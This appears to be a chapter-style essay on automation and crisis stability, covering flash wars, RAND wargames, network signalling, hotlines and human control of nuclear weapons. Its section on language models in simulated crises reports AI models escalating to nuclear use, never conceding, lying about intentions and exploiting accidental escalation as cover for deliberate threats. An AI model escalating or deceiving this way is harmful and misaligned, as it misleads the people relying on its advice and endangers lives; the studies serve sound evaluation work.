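Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, used the 2010 stock market "flash crash" in his 2018 book *Army of None* to describe a possible "flash war", in which opposing machines escalate before people can intervene. He also pointed out that opposing forces, unlike traders, have no common authority that can pause a fight or cancel a missile strike. During the crash, an automatic circuit breaker at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced more circuit breakers.

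The comparison with automated trading fits cyber and electronic warfare better than air combat. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in the half-minute that a missile takes to fly 40 kilometres. Two groups of drones would have time for only a few rounds of missile fire, although they could jam each other much faster. War also has no equivalent of the investors who help stop a market crash by buying when prices fall too far.

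CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also describes a slower version of the problem, in which defence planners rely on recommendations from brittle software they can't inspect. Circuit breakers would not help much, because people would be making each decision, perhaps over several days, based on bad advice.

### A wargame with autonomous systems

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame of a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals rivals send each other, especially signals that they want to de-escalate.

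The players switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to force the other driver to swerve. But giving up control this way removes the person who could stop a mistake. The signal also works only if the opponent notices it, and an opponent may not be able to see a digital change.

RAND called its report exploratory, and a wargame can't show how likely a real war is. Designers choose scenarios that are likely to cause trouble, so if four out of ten games end in war, it doesn't follow that a real crisis has a 40 percent chance of ending in war. Designers also decide how the machines behave. For a different RAND game, about ground combat, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent robotic vehicles (*An Experiment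 in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Different statistics might have produced a different winner.

Wargames are better at revealing ways a war could start than at estimating how likely each one is. If players find that one side's rule for lost communications links triggers the other side's rule for responding to massed drones, designers can change the first rule whether or not the problem is likely.

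### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also run crisis games with language models in place of people. Planners may use these models to suggest or compare courses of action, but the models don't fly fighters, so the games are more relevant to the advice commanders receive than to how a drone would react to a radar.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three AI models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced its intentions, and could lie. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive action, and only that side knew it was an accident.

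Both sides went at least as far as nuclear threats or displays in 95 percent of the games. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to the level of tactical nuclear strikes or beyond in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, even when it was losing.

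Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those an accident had raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. One reasoned that an unintended escalation could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent would take both as part of a plan.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it rarely escalated to the nuclear level and lost every game against the other models, which came to exploit its restraint. With a deadline, it always escalated to the nuclear level and won three-quarters of its games. The games without a deadline suggest that an opponent may respond to restraint by demanding more, so weaker replies may not stop escalation as they do in the simple model. Payne notes that the deadlines came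 with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The course of a game also depended on which models played each other. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40. An air force that tested a system against only one opponent could therefore badly misjudge how the system would behave against another.

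Still, the tournament had only 21 games, and the models played leaders of invented superpowers, one of whom was inclined to take risks. Every game also had a winner, which may have encouraged aggression. There were no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

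A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and varied the country that the model was advising. They asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats to use them were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

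Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes comparing them more informative. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 percent of games that long, well below the 64 percent Payne found. The two measures are not identical, because Payne's figure includes threats of all-out nuclear attack, but an opponent that keeps escalating probably explains much of the gap. A model may escalate in a long crisis even if it seems restrained when answering single questions.

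The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and 24 percent of the time a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. A commander who asked the same question twice might get a threat of nuclear force the first time and a recommendation to do nothing the second.

Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies, which the models sometimes mentioned, rather than bias. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models, by up to eight percentage points.

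Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these, and their multiple-choice questions left out options such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. They do not think any of the models is suited to making nuclear decisions. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a few test questions are not enough to establish that a model would give safe advice in a crisis, though neither shows how real forces would behave.

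### Signalling through networks

Werner Dahm proposed constantly changing networks as a defence against intruders. In the US Air Force's Technology Horizons, he suggested changing a network's layout faster as tension rose, although this would somewhat reduce performance. An adversary could detect the faster changes, so they would also signal that the United States was better prepared to survive a cyber attack.

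Protecting networks as a signal is cheaper and less provocative than sending bombers, but its meaning is less clear. A country might protect its networks because it fears an attack or because it is about to launch one and expects retaliation. Only an opponent watching those networks closely, possibly from inside them, will notice the signal.

Automating the signal could create the kind of loop it is meant to prevent. Suppose Blue's network changes faster whenever it detects more probing. Red's spying software loses track of the computers it was watching and probes harder to find them again. Blue's software detects the extra probing and changes the network even faster. Each side might read the other's behaviour as preparation for war, although both programs act only to restore what their side had before.

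Blue could reduce the risk by telling Red in advance what the faster changes mean and by requiring a person to approve each increase. Capping the rate of changes would also help, and would keep the network from slowing to a halt. Software that retaliated for the probing would be even riskier.

### When better information calms a crisis

Faster machines can ease a crisis by giving leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile will arrive in ten minutes and people need eight minutes to work out where it is going. Their leaders then have two minutes to decide what to do. If software can work out the missile's path in one minute, they have nine. They might learn that the missile is heading for empty sea, or use the extra time to call the country that launched it. The gain disappears if commanders strike sooner instead.

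The Department of the Air Force expects sensors and AI to make surprises rare, forecasting in its 2050 report that nothing would happen in war "without a reasonable chance of being noticed and understood". But events are much easier to notice than to understand. For example, a satellite can show that bombers have left their hangars, but not whether they left to attack or to avoid being hit on the ground. Opponents will also try to deceive the sensors, and in cyber warfare people may have no time to use what they learn.

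*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives another reason to expect less danger, which is that experience with AI may reduce automation bias. The Patriot crews' misplaced trust in their computer makes this less convincing.

The other, better argument is that stability depends mainly on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in reply. A country that fears losing all its missiles in the next ten minutes has no time to check a warning, but safe missile submarines remove that fear. AI could still weaken stability if it made hidden submarines or mobile missiles easier to find.

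Waiting helped during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. American officials had already planned to respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, and a machine following that plan would have done so. President John F. Kennedy held back. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not ordered the shot.

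### Hotlines and agreed limits

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, partly because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline could let one side explain that a drone had malfunctioned, but a call takes minutes, which is too slow to interrupt an exchange that is over in 20 seconds. A hotline therefore has to be combined with caps or delays that hold the machines back while people talk.

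The other side also has to answer the call and believe what it hears. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. In Payne's games, some models tried to exploit their own accidents, which illustrates why a rival might doubt that an incident was accidental even if it took the call.

Rivals could agree on limits before a crisis. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks. Similar rules for drones could set minimum distances or forbid jamming near certain bases. Both sides could check compliance with radar, which would avoid the problem Kendall raised about inspecting software.

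The Department of the Air Force expects that arms control won't limit the major powers' forces in 2050, partly because China has shown little interest in it. Countries could still agree on rules of behaviour, which would let them keep all their weapons. Each side can also cap or delay its own systems' actions without an agreement. This is easiest when waiting does little harm, as with extra jamming or sending more drones.

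### Human control of nuclear weapons

In the Flight Plan, the US Air Force acknowledged that nuclear strikes by uncrewed aircraft might become technically feasible before the safeguards were ready. It did not rule out such strikes, and it assigned a headquarters office to work with the military's joint staff and regional commanders to determine what part uncrewed aircraft should play in the nuclear force.

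Official policy has since become clearer. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea.

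The Lima statement is useful because it sets a clear expectation for the decision in which a mistake would be worst. But it is not a treaty, it includes no way to check compliance, and the Shenzhen talks did not extend it in writing to other weapons. It also covers fewer actions than the American policy, because it does not mention the software that informs the decision.

The person who decides may depend on that software as heavily as the Patriot crews did on theirs. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If software had also assessed the warning and prepared options for his superiors, they might have had less reason to doubt the warning.

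A fight between conventional weapons could also lead to nuclear war, even if only humans can decide to use nuclear weapons. Some radars and satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If autonomous drones destroyed a radar that a country relied on to detect nuclear missiles, its leaders might think a nuclear attack was about to begin and have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own nuclear missiles.
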